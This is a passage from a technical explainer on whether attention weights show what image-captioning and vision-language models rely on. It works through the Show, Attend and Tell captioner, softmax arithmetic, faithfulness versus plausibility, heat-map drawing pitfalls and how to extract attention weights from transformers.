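# Attention Weights as Evidence of What a Sequence Model Uses, with Image Captioning as the Main Example

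## What attention weights are and what they are asked to show

Attention weights are numbers that set how much of each part of an input a neural network mixes into one step of its output. Image captioning is a convenient example because anyone can check the input by eye. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) illustrates its captioning model with a photograph that the model captioned "A bird flying over a body of water". The model writes the caption word by word, and before each word it gives every part of the photograph a weight. Someone who has the model can draw the weights for "bird" over the photograph as a heat map. People may take a bright patch on the bird as evidence that the model used that part of the image for the word. Whether they are right depends on how the weights enter the computation and on what they mean by "used".

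A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a caption about a cat perched on a banana tree, in which the model writes "perched" as two tokens, "per" and "ched". Xu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 10,000 whole words, so each token in their captioner is a whole word.

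Their model has an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the text. The encoder here is a convolutional network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. It takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each. The numbers at one position form a hidden vector (early papers write "annotation vector"), so there are 196 hidden vectors, each tied to a place in the picture. The decoder is a recurrent network, which keeps a running state and updates it at every word. At each step it combines that state with the word chosen at the previous step and a summary of the image, and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. By the time the decoder reaches "water", its state reflects the seven words before it.

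Attention supplies the summary of the image. A small network compares each hidden vector with the decoder's current state and gives the vector an alignment score. A normalization step turns the 196 scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The decoder then receives the context vector, which is the sum of the hidden vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The model computes new weights for each word, so the eight words about the bird have eight attention maps.

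### From one fixed vector to weighted parts

Earlier models of this kind had no attention weights to plot. In machine translation, the encoder compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector, which was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and the decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. Their model instead kept one hidden vector per source word, and the decoder computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation.

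They trained both designs on the same English and French text and compared them by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the fixed-vector model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. The fixed-vector model's scores fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while the attention model trained on the longer sentences showed no decline at 50 words and beyond. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-vector model translated the first half correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé", which means "based on his state of health".

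Captioning had a similar problem. Most neural captioners before 2015 represented the photograph by a single vector from the top layer of an image network, and one of them gave the decoder this vector only once, before the first word. Xu and colleagues argued that such a vector loses details that a richer caption needs. They took their hidden vectors from a lower layer, where each still corresponds to a place in the picture, and applied the weighting scheme from translation to them.

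Attention entered both fields as a way to get better output. Being able to look at the weights was a bonus, though both groups emphasized it. Bahdanau and colleagues called the weights "an intuitive way to inspect" which source words went with which translated words. They printed four examples, one they chose and three drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. In the chosen example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the weights correctly follow the reversed word order, linking "zone" to "Area", the last word of the English phrase. Xu and colleagues spoke of visualizing what the model "sees", showed maps that fall on the right object along with maps for mistaken captions, and found that the alignments "agree very strongly with human intuition".

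This support is thin, because both papers measure only the quality of the translations and captions. Their evidence for the maps consists of selected pictures, three random sentences, and the remark that the result looks right. Such pictures show that good-looking maps exist, but not how often they occur. Many researchers nonetheless later treated the weights as explanations. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists the captioning paper among the early examples and traces the dispute that began in 2019 over whether the weights explain anything.

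### Three questions put to one map

People use the same heat map to answer different questions. They may want to know where the bird is in the photograph, which hidden vectors the decoder read from when it generated "bird", or what the word depended on, meaning what would have to change in the photograph for the decoder to generate a different word.

The bird's location in the image does not depend on the captioner, so a person or an unrelated object detector can identify it.

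In the 2015 captioner, the attention weights show almost by definition what the decoder read from, because they are the proportions in which one step of arithmetic combined the 196 hidden vectors into the context vector. They don't show exactly which pixels the decoder used, because a hidden vector is not a patch of pixels. In the translation model, each hidden vector carries information about the entire source sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position.

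It is harder to tell from an attention map what a word depended on, because the context vector is only one of the decoder's inputs. Few words are likely to follow "a body of" in English, so a decoder trained on many captions may give the caption's last word, "water", a high probability whatever is in the photograph. The weights have to sum to one, so there will still be a map for "water", and it may well fall on the lake. The word "bird" might also depend on something other than the bird. If most of the coastal photographs in the training data had gulls in them, the model might write "bird" largely because it detected sea and sky. A map that was brightest on the bird would then locate it correctly but misrepresent what the word depended on.

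The early papers did not keep these questions separate. Xu and colleagues described a weight as the relative importance of a location "in blending" the vectors, which is about reading. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source position in generating the word, which is a claim about dependence.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An attention map is plausible to the extent that it highlights the parts of the input people consider relevant, and faithful to the extent that it highlights the parts the output depended on. Drawing a box around the bird and calculating how much of the weight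 falls inside it therefore measures plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, make the same point about text, where agreement between the passages a model highlights and those human annotators marked does not establish that the model relied on them.

People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached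 those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake such an explanation for the model's actual grounds.

An accurate map can be valuable even when it looks wrong. If the captioner really did use the sea and sky to produce "bird", a map highlighting the sea would look wrong to everyone, but someone debugging the captioner would need it.

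Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than calling it faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find some input on which it fails. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers still have only indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation method.

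### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

"Depended on" can mean that a region of the image was necessary for a word or that it was sufficient. The region is necessary if the model no longer writes the word once the region is removed, and sufficient if the model still writes the word from that region alone. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives everyday examples: air is necessary for human life, and being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. Neither condition implies the other, since air alone doesn't keep a person alive, and fish have spines without being mammals.

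As *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) explains, one tests whether a feature is necessary by changing it and checking whether the output changes. To test whether it is sufficient, one holds it fixed, varies everything else, and checks whether the output stays the same. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. If a photograph shows two birds, the model can still write "bird" when either one is covered, so neither bird is necessary, though each may be sufficient. If a safe opens only with two keys, each key is necessary but not sufficient.

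Chen and colleagues apply both ideas to single words in the captions that current models produce. They divide the photograph into small regions and search for a set of regions that makes two quantities high together: the probability of the word when the model receives only those regions, and one minus its probability when the model receives all the others. In both cases the prompt and the earlier words of the caption stay in place. If those earlier words alone make the word probable, as with "water" in "a body of water", almost any region will appear sufficient and none necessary. They therefore also track how much the word's probability changes as they add regions one by one. If it hardly changes, they attribute the word to patterns in language more than to the image.

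An input's contribution to a word in a caption is its share of the word's logit, the raw score the model gives the word before turning scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "bird" is 10, with 6 points coming from the region with the bird, 1 from the rest of the image and 3 from the words already written. The region then contributes 60 percent of the logit. It may still be unnecessary, if the other 4 points are enough to put "bird" ahead of every other word.

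Dividing the score this way is simple only when the parts act separately. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without endorsing them, the assumptions behind heat maps in general that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. When parts interact, as the two keys do, each part's share depends on the rule for dividing the score. The Shapley value, a well-known rule from game theory, averages what a part adds over all the orders in which the parts could be added. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) works out how the Shapley value relates to necessity and sufficiency.

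The attention weights for a word divide the context vector among the inputs. The model computes the word's score several steps later, so the weights are not shares of that score, although they look like contributions to it because they are positive and sum to one.

### From one map per word to a thousand

The 2015 captioner has one set of attention weights per word, while a present-day vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes image tokens as input, has many. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual design as a single stream of image and text tokens, of which the model generates only the text. The models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) allow up to 1,120 tokens per image, and the 12-billion-parameter version has no separate image encoder and instead feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels almost directly into the language model. Every standard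 layer in a VLM applies attention to the joined sequence, so image tokens exchange information with one another as well as with the text, as *VISion On Request* (2026) notes. The weights for a caption word therefore cover the prompt and the earlier words as well as the image. Each layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own weights. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,152 sets of weights for a single word.

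Some newer models have layers that produce no attention map. *CAR* (2026), a paper on discarding image tokens to save computation, reports that 24 of the 32 decoder layers in Qwen3.5-9B, and 48 of the 64 in Qwen3.8-27B, compute no softmax attention. These layers write the tokens one by one into a recurrent state of fixed size, somewhat like the fixed vector of the early translation models.

With so many maps, it is easy to find one that falls on the right object, but switching heads off can test whether the model depends on them. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs a description of an object and asked for a box around it. They ranked the heads by how much weight each placed on the correct object, then switched off the top ten. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell from 91 percent to 33 when the ranking used weights from the moment the model was writing its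 answer, but only to 80 when it used weights from the moment the model was reading the description. Both rankings favoured heads with weight on the right object, yet accuracy depended far more on one group than the other. The size of the difference varies between models, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B switching off either group was about equally damaging.

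## How alignment scores become weights and weights become a word

Each attention map comes from the same short calculation, whether a model produces one map per word or a thousand. The calculation is easiest to follow in the 2015 captioner, because that model does it once per word and weighs only image regions.

### One step of the 2015 captioner

Call the 196 hidden vectors from the 14 by 14 grid $a_1, \dots, a_{196}$. Each has 512 numbers, and they stay the same for the whole caption. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the decoder's state at the end of the previous step and $y_{t-1}$ the word it chose there. Step $t$ starts with an alignment score for each region $i$:

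$$e_{ti} = f(a_i, h_{t-1})$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network. Xu and colleagues describe it only as a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of stacked layers, but Bahdanau and colleagues wrote theirs out. In the captioner's notation it is

$$f(a_i, h_{t-1}) = v^\top \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U a_i)$$

$W$ and $U$ are tables of learned numbers that convert the state and the hidden vector into lists of equal length (1,000 entries in the translation model). The network adds the two lists entry by entry, then applies the function tanh, which maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Another learned list, $v$, determines how much each entry counts towards the score. The product $U a_i$ does not depend on the word being generated, so the model can compute it once per position and reuse it for every word.

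Without the tanh, every word of the caption would have the same attention map. Each score would be the sum of a part that depends only on the state and a part that depends only on the region. The state's part would be the same for all 196 regions, so the normalization that comes next would cancel it, leaving only the region's part, which doesn't change from word to word.

That normalization is the softmax:

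$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{196} \exp(e_{tk})}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between their scores. A region that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 5 higher gets about 148 times.

The context vector is the weighted sum, $z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$, and has 512 numbers, like each of the vectors that went into it. The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a separate memory. It updates its state and then computes a logit for each word in the vocabulary:

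$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(E y_{t-1},\, h_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

$$\text{logits} = L_o\,(E y_{t-1} + L_h h_t + L_z z_t)$$

The vector $E y_{t-1}$ represents the previous word, and $L_o$, $L_h$ and $L_z$ are three more learned tables. A second softmax, over the 10,000 words, turns the logits into probabilities, and the model uses these to pick the word.

The context vector therefore affects the word in two ways: directly through $L_z$, and through the new state $h_t$, where the LSTM mixes it with what it has kept from earlier steps. Information from the photograph also reaches the decoder without passing through attention. Xu and colleagues compute the decoder's starting state from the plain average of all 196 hidden vectors, so even a region that gets almost no weight at any step has an equal share in that state.

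### A step with four regions

Suppose a photograph has only four regions, showing a bird, sky, water and an empty corner, and the decoder is about to write "bird".

| Region | Alignment score | Attention weight | Score of the region's vector for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | 0.399 | 3 |
| Sky | 1 | 0.147 | −1 |
| Water | 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| Empty corner | 2 | 0.399 | 0.05 |

The exponentials of the alignment scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 7.39. They add up to 18.50, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

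The last column rests on a simplification. In this example the read-out, meaning the step from context vector to logits, is linear: it keeps the direct route through $L_z$ and leaves out the one through the LSTM. Each region's vector then has a fixed score for "bird", which is what it would add to the word's logit if it had all the weight. The context vector adds the weighted sum of these scores:

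$$0.399 \times 3 + 0.147 \times (-1) + 0.054 \times 0.5 + 0.399 \times 0.05 \approx 1.10$$

Adding 1.10 to the logit for "bird" triples its odds against any word whose logit the context vector doesn't change. The bird's region and the empty corner have the same weight, but nearly all of the increase comes from the bird's region. In the real captioner, the LSTM also passes the context vector through nonlinear functions, so how much a region adds to a word's logit depends on what else is in the sum.

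### Soft and hard attention

The calculation above is soft attention, which blends all the regions. Xu and colleagues also trained a captioner with hard attention, which computes the same kind of weights but uses them as probabilities to pick one region at random at each step. That region's vector alone becomes the context vector. With the numbers in the table, it would pick the bird and the empty corner 40 percent of the time each, and the logit for "bird" would gain 3 when it picked the bird and 0.05 when it picked the corner.

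Averaged over many draws, hard attention gives a gain of 1.10, the same as soft attention, because the soft context vector is the expected value of the hard one. With the LSTM back in the model, the two agree only approximately. Xu and colleagues present soft attention as an approximation to averaging over every region that hard attention might have picked.

A weight of 0.147 on the sky therefore means different things in the two captioners. With soft attention, the sky's vector always makes up 14.7 percent of the blend. With hard attention, it is the entire context vector in about one run out of seven and absent from the others. Someone studying a caption from the hard version should record which region the model picked as well as the probabilities, since only that region's vector was used at that step.

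Blending lets the model use more than one source word when it chooses an output word. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of "the man", which their model translated as "l'homme". Whether "the" becomes "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depends on the noun after it. The model's weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man", whereas a hard choice would have left one of them out.

The two kinds of attention also need different training. Soft attention is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation can compute how a small change in each score would affect the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Hard attention picks a region at random, and backpropagation can't pass through that choice, so Xu and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. The model picks regions, and training makes those picks more likely if the correct caption's probability beats a running average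 of earlier results. This gives noisy estimates of how each score affects the loss. To reduce the noise, they added a term that rewards spreading the probabilities out, and with probability one half for each image, they used the soft blend instead of the random pick.

Neither hard nor soft attention produced clearly better captions. On COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, hard attention scored higher on BLEU-4 (25.0 to 24.3), which measures overlap with human captions in phrases of up to four words. Soft attention scored higher on METEOR (23.90 to 23.04), another measure of agreement with human captions. Most later models use soft attention.

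### The gate and the coverage penalty

The soft captioner has two additions that change how its maps should be read. One is a gate, a single number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 that the decoder computes from its previous state and multiplies into the whole context vector:

$$z_t = \beta_t \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$$

Xu and colleagues included the gate so that the decoder could rely more on the image for some words and more on its language model for others. They observed that it tends to be larger when the decoder is describing an object, though they gave no figures.

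In the four-region example, a gate of 0.9 would reduce the 1.10 to 0.99, and a gate of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.11. The four weights, and any heat map of them, would be the same in both cases. With a gate, a weight gives a region's share of what the decoder took from the image at that step, while the product $\beta_t \alpha_{ti}$ is closer to the amount taken from that region. The gate is therefore worth saving along with the weights.

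The other addition is a penalty on uneven coverage. The weights sum to one at each step, but nothing in the softmax controls how much weight a region gets over the caption as a whole, so the decoder could ignore parts of the photograph entirely. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues added a term to the training loss, in which $C$ is the number of words and $\lambda$ sets the strength:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{196} \Big(1 - \sum_{t=1}^{C} \alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

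The penalty would be zero if each region's total weight over the caption were one, but captions of ordinary length are too short for that. An eight-word caption has only eight units of weight across 196 regions, an average of about 0.04 each. Because the regions' totals always add up to $C$, expanding the square gives the sum of the squared totals plus a constant, and the target of one affects only the constant. The sum of squares is smallest when all the totals are equal, so in practice the penalty pushes the model to spread its weight evenly over the picture by the end of the caption.

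Xu and colleagues report that the penalty raised their scores and made the captions more descriptive. It also makes the maps harder to interpret, since a patch of empty sky may get weight at some step only because it has had little so far. The penalty is computed from $\alpha_{ti}$ without the gate $\beta_t$, so the decoder could reduce much of it by spreading weight over the leftover regions at steps where $\beta_t$ is small and the image hardly affects the word. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

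### Queries, keys and values

Transformers compute the scores differently. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the small scoring network with a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. An attention head first multiplies the vector at each position by learned tables to make shorter vectors. The position that is gathering information supplies a query $q$, and each position it can read from supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head then computes

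$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys. It was 64 in their model, which had eight heads per layer. Dot products are much faster than the scoring network on real hardware, because a computer can do all of them at once as a matrix multiplication.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the softmax weights from becoming too extreme. If the entries of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For $d_k = 64$, the scores then typically differ by 8 or more, and a difference of 8 gives one position about 3,000 times the weight of another. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls in that range because small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings their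 variance back to 1.

The separate value vectors matter more for interpreting the maps. The 2015 captioner scores and sums the same vector $a_i$. In a transformer, the weight depends on the key, but the layer sums weighted values, which come from a different learned matrix. A position can therefore have a key that matches many queries but a value that adds almost nothing. The layer also concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix, so how much a head's weights matter depends on that matrix too.

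Models also differ in which positions share the attention weight. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes vision-language models with cross-attention layers, where the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. The weights over the image then sum to one, as in 2015. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) describes the more common single-stream design, where one softmax covers both the text and the image. A model with a separate encoder can also work this way. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), each decoder layer in Google's T5Gemma 2 applies a single softmax to the encoder's output and the decoder's own earlier positions together.

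Adding one text token with a score of 4 to the four regions lowers the bird's weight from 0.399 to 0.101. The token's exponential is 54.6, so it takes 75 percent of the weight, and the other three regions' weights shrink by the same factor as the bird's. A heat map of the image part alone, with its colours scaled to its own maximum, would look the same as before.

The design also affects what an image token contains when the decoder attends to it. In Gemma 3, the decoder-only model from which Google built T5Gemma 2, image tokens can attend to one another but not to a question that comes after them, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. T5Gemma 2 encodes the image and the prompt together, so the question can change the image vectors. Equal weights on the same patch may therefore carry quite different information in the two models.

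Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot give every position negligible weight, even when none is relevant. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a forced choice imposed by the softmax. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one remedy, used in two text-only models. Each head has an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which takes a share of the weight but has no value vector. If that term had a score of 4 in the four-region example, the regions would get the same weights as with the extra text token, but the remaining 75 percent would add nothing to the context vector. This is equivalent to multiplying the context vector by 0.25, much like the 2015 gate.

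Explicit gates have also returned. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to language models and got the best results by multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The gate reduced the average share of attention weight on the first token of the text from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent. Without the gate, that token was an attention sink, a position that draws heavy weight in many contexts though its content has little bearing on the output. One version of the gate uses a single number per head, like $\beta_t$. The version that scored best overall uses a separate number for every entry of the head's output, so no single factor can turn the weights into amounts. Qwen lists gated attention in 10 of the 40 layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a vision-language model.

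### What follows from the formulas alone

Attention weights depend on how the regions' scores compare with each other. Adding 100 to all four scores in the example would leave every weight unchanged, and if all four regions scored −5, each would still get a weight of 0.25. A large weight shows that a region scored higher than the others, which can happen even when it matches the decoder's state poorly. The weight also depends on the number of regions. Adding a second empty corner with a score of 2 would lower the bird's weight from 0.399 to 0.285, even though the bird's vector and score would stay the same.

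How far the weights spread is partly a design choice. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves that softmax weights are the exact solution to a trade-off between favouring high scores and keeping the weights spread out. The number that divides the scores, $\sqrt{d_k}$ in a standard transformer, sets the balance. Other ways of normalizing balance the two differently. Sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, would turn the scores 2, 1, 0 and 2 into 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The faint patches of a softmax map on the sky and the water would disappear, although the scores had not changed.

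The decoder also computes the weights before it chooses the word $y_t$, which appears nowhere in the formulas for $e_{ti}$ and $\alpha_{ti}$. If the decoder gives "bird" a probability of 0.6 and "plane" 0.3, the map is the same whichever one it picks, so the map by itself cannot explain why the caption has "bird" and not "plane". In the 2015 captioner, the weights don't depend on the previous word either, because the scores use $h_{t-1}$, which the decoder computed before it chose $y_{t-1}$. For a given image, the map for the second word is the same whether the caption starts with "A" or "Two". In a transformer, the weights do depend on the previous word, because the query comes from the position of the latest token, but the model still computes them before it chooses the next word.

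Finally, training usually gives the model no information about where it should look. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their scoring network together with the rest of the model, using only the loss on the translated words. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, worked out what such a loss does to the scores. Let $g_i$ be how much the loss would fall, to a first approximation, per unit of extra weight on position $i$, and $\bar g$ the average of these numbers under the current weights. Training then pushes each score in proportion to

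$$\alpha_i\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

Training raises a position's score if its vector helps more than the current average and lowers it if the vector helps less. Litman shows that this update has the same mathematical form as a reinforcement-learning update that compares each choice with an average, so the training signals for soft and hard attention are closely related.

In the four-region example, suppose "bird" is the correct word and the regions' vectors add nothing to any other word's logit. The pushes on the scores are then 0.76 for the bird, −0.31 for the sky, −0.03 for the water and −0.42 for the empty corner, each multiplied by one minus the probability the model already gives "bird". The water's score falls because its vector favours "bird", but less than the average does. The corner's score falls most because it has a large weight that would raise the logit for "bird" more if moved elsewhere.

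Training moves weight towards positions that help to predict the words, which is a reason to take the weights seriously. But in a transformer the value vectors change as well. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the value vector at a position that gets more weight also adapts more to the queries that read from it, which increases the position's weight further. Xu and colleagues' captioner avoids this particular loop because they left the image encoder unchanged while training the rest.

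The loss on a word also has less effect on its attention weights as the model becomes sure of the word. If "a body of" already makes "water" nearly certain, the loss on "water" has almost no effect on where its weights fall. They may still fall on the lake because the scoring network that produces them learned from other words. The coverage penalty's effect does not weaken in the same way, so during training it may shape the attention map for predictable words more than the loss on those words does.

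## How to draw an attention map

The 2015 captioner produces 196 attention weights for each word. Turning them into a heat map takes four steps:

1. Save the weights from the step at which the decoder writes the word.
2. Arrange them in 14 rows of 14, following the encoder's grid.
3. Enlarge the grid by 16 in each direction, which gives 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the network's input.
4. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and lay it over the picture.

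This is the procedure Xu and colleagues describe. The factor is 16 because their image network halves the picture's width and height four times.

The map covers only the part of the photograph that the network received. Xu and colleagues resize each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keep the central 224 by 224 square. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, that square covers about 57 percent of the area. Stretching the map over the full photograph would put most of the bright patches in the wrong place. A bird near the left edge may have no weight only because it was outside the crop.

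Each square in the heat map covers 16 by 16 pixels, but the hidden vector behind it depends on a much larger area, its receptive field. Xu and colleagues note that these fields overlap heavily. Counting back through the filters of their 19-layer network gives a receptive field about 250 pixels across, wider than the input image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually affect the vector most, so a bright square is a reasonable guess at which part of the image the model used. Still, the vector for a patch of sky can carry information about the bird next to it, which the heat map doesn't show.

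The blur removes the blocky edges and makes the map look more precise than it is. Xu and colleagues do not give the width of their filter. If its standard deviation were 16 pixels, the width of one cell, a cell that had all the weight would keep only about 14 percent of it after the blur. Two bright cells with a dark cell between them would merge into one patch, with the brightest point in the dark cell. The unblurred grid is worth checking before reading anything into the exact position of a peak.

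### What the colours hide

Plotting software usually gives the smallest value in each map the darkest colour and the largest value the brightest. The table shows the effect on two maps in which the bird covers 9 of the 196 cells.

| | Concentrated map | Nearly flat map |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each bird cell | 0.1000 | 0.0060 |
| Weight of each other cell | 0.0005 | 0.0051 |
| Share of all weight on the bird | 90% | 5.4% |
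| Bird cells after stretching | 1 | 1 |
| Other cells after stretching | 0 | 0 |
| Other cells after dividing by the maximum only | 0.005 | 0.84 |

After stretching, the two heat maps are identical. In the first, nearly all of the context vector comes from the bird's cells. In the second, the bird's cells get 5.4 percent of the weight, compared with the 4.6 percent they would get if the weights were even.

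Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum keeps the flat map looking flat, but still hides how large the weights are. A colour scale that starts at zero and is the same for every word in the caption avoids both problems. Printing the peak as a multiple of the even weight, 1/196, also helps. The peak is 19.6 times the even weight in the concentrated map and 1.2 times in the flat one. One divided by the sum of the squared weights is also useful, because it estimates how many cells share the weight. It is 11 for the concentrated map and 196 for the flat one.

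Published maps often use stretched or normalized colours. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) normalizes each map and draws it in rainbow colours, from dark blue to red. It uses the rainbow scale because that is the norm for such maps, but acknowledges that the scale is controversial. One objection is that it can make a smooth change in value look like a sharp boundary where the hue changes.

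### Grids and detected objects

Many later captioners attend to regions instead of grid cells. An object detector first draws boxes around things in the photograph, and each box supplies one hidden vector and gets one attention weight. To draw the map, one colours each box by its weight.

These maps are easy to read, partly because the detector has already found the objects. Whichever box gets the most weight, the bright area will outline something recognizable. If the detector missed the bird, there is no bird box to receive weight. If it drew two boxes around the bird, they may split the weight, and a box around the boat may be brightest even though the bird has more weight in total. Where boxes overlap, the map also depends on whether the software adds their weights or shows the larger one.

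*Areas of Attention for Image Captioning* (Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) compared three kinds of region in the same captioner: a fixed grid, boxes from a separate program that proposes likely objects, and regions whose position and shape the captioner learned to adjust for each image. The captioner produced its best captions with the learned regions, and it needed fewer of them. The comparison measured caption quality, so it does not establish which kind of map is more faithful.

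Their captioner also scores every pair of word and region together. Unlike ordinary attention, it can therefore give different region weights, and so different maps, for "bird" and "plane" at the same step.

Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara (2022), in *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, trained three captioners with detected regions and again with a grid of 49 patches, each 32 pixels square. For each noun in a caption, they used gradients instead of raw attention weights to score the regions, then checked how close in meaning the detector's label for the highest-scoring region was to the noun. In their *M²* Transformer, this measure was 80.2 out of 100 with detected regions and 70.0 with patches, although the captions were about equally good. The comparison favours detected regions, because for the patch-based models they added up pixel scores inside boxes those models had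 never used.

### Getting the weights out of a transformer

A transformer computes attention weights in every head, but the software often doesn't keep them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the 2026 documentation for its widely used Transformers library, explains that basic attention stores a full matrix, while faster implementations rearrange the computation to avoid storing it. The matrix has a row for every token that gathers information and a column for every token it can read from. The default is PyTorch's "sdpa", one of the faster implementations, and an attention function does not have to return weights. The "eager" option computes the full matrix.

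The user also has to request the attention weights. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library leaves them out unless the call includes `output_attentions=True`. Even then, the user may want to check that the weights were returned. *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned (#43657)* describes a bug in version 5 of the library that made the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, return no attention weights. The maintainers have since fixed it.

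Keeping every matrix takes a lot of memory. Park and colleagues measured how much in InternVL3-8B, a VLM with 784 heads. With 256 image tokens, eager attention needed 15.1 GiB and a fast implementation needed 14.9 GiB. With 3,328 image tokens, eager attention needed 34.6 GiB and took about twice as long as the fast implementation, which needed 16.0 GiB. The matrices account for most of the gap in memory, since a matrix of 3,328 by 3,328 has 11 million entries, and 784 of them at two bytes per entry take about 16 GiB.

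A map for one word needs only one row of each matrix, about 2.6 million numbers across all 784 heads. Park and colleagues therefore run the model with fast attention and recompute only the rows they need. To recompute a row, one saves each layer's queries and keys after the model has added position information to them, then applies the softmax formula to that row's query and the saved keys. To check for mistakes, one can multiply the recomputed weights by the values, which should reproduce the head's output.

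For short inputs, it is simpler to generate the caption with the fast attention implementation, switch to "eager" without reloading the model, and run the finished caption through the model once. Hugging Face's documentation also shows how to set the implementation separately for the language model and the image encoder.

Some layers have no ordinary attention weights to return. In Qwen3.5-9B, only eight of the 32 layers use softmax attention, so an average over "all layers" covers only those eight. Information from the image can also reach the word through the other 24, and no attention map will show it. Comparing the number of matrices returned with the number of layers shows whether a model has such layers.

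Other layers use ordinary attention over a limited range. The library has separate masks for sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to tokens within a set distance back, and for layers that divide the sequence into fixed blocks. If the window is 1,024 tokens and the image came 2,000 tokens earlier, every image token has a weight of exactly zero in that layer. These zeros result from the layer's design and are not evidence that the image was irrelevant to the word. It is better to leave such layers out of an average because they would dilute it.

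### Finding the row that produced the word

In a decoder-only model, the weights used to produce a word are in the row of the token before it. The model reads a token at each position and predicts the next one. For the caption "A bird flying over a body of water", the rows line up like this:

| Token at the row's position | Word the model produces from that row |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | A |
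| A | bird |
| bird | flying |
| flying | over |

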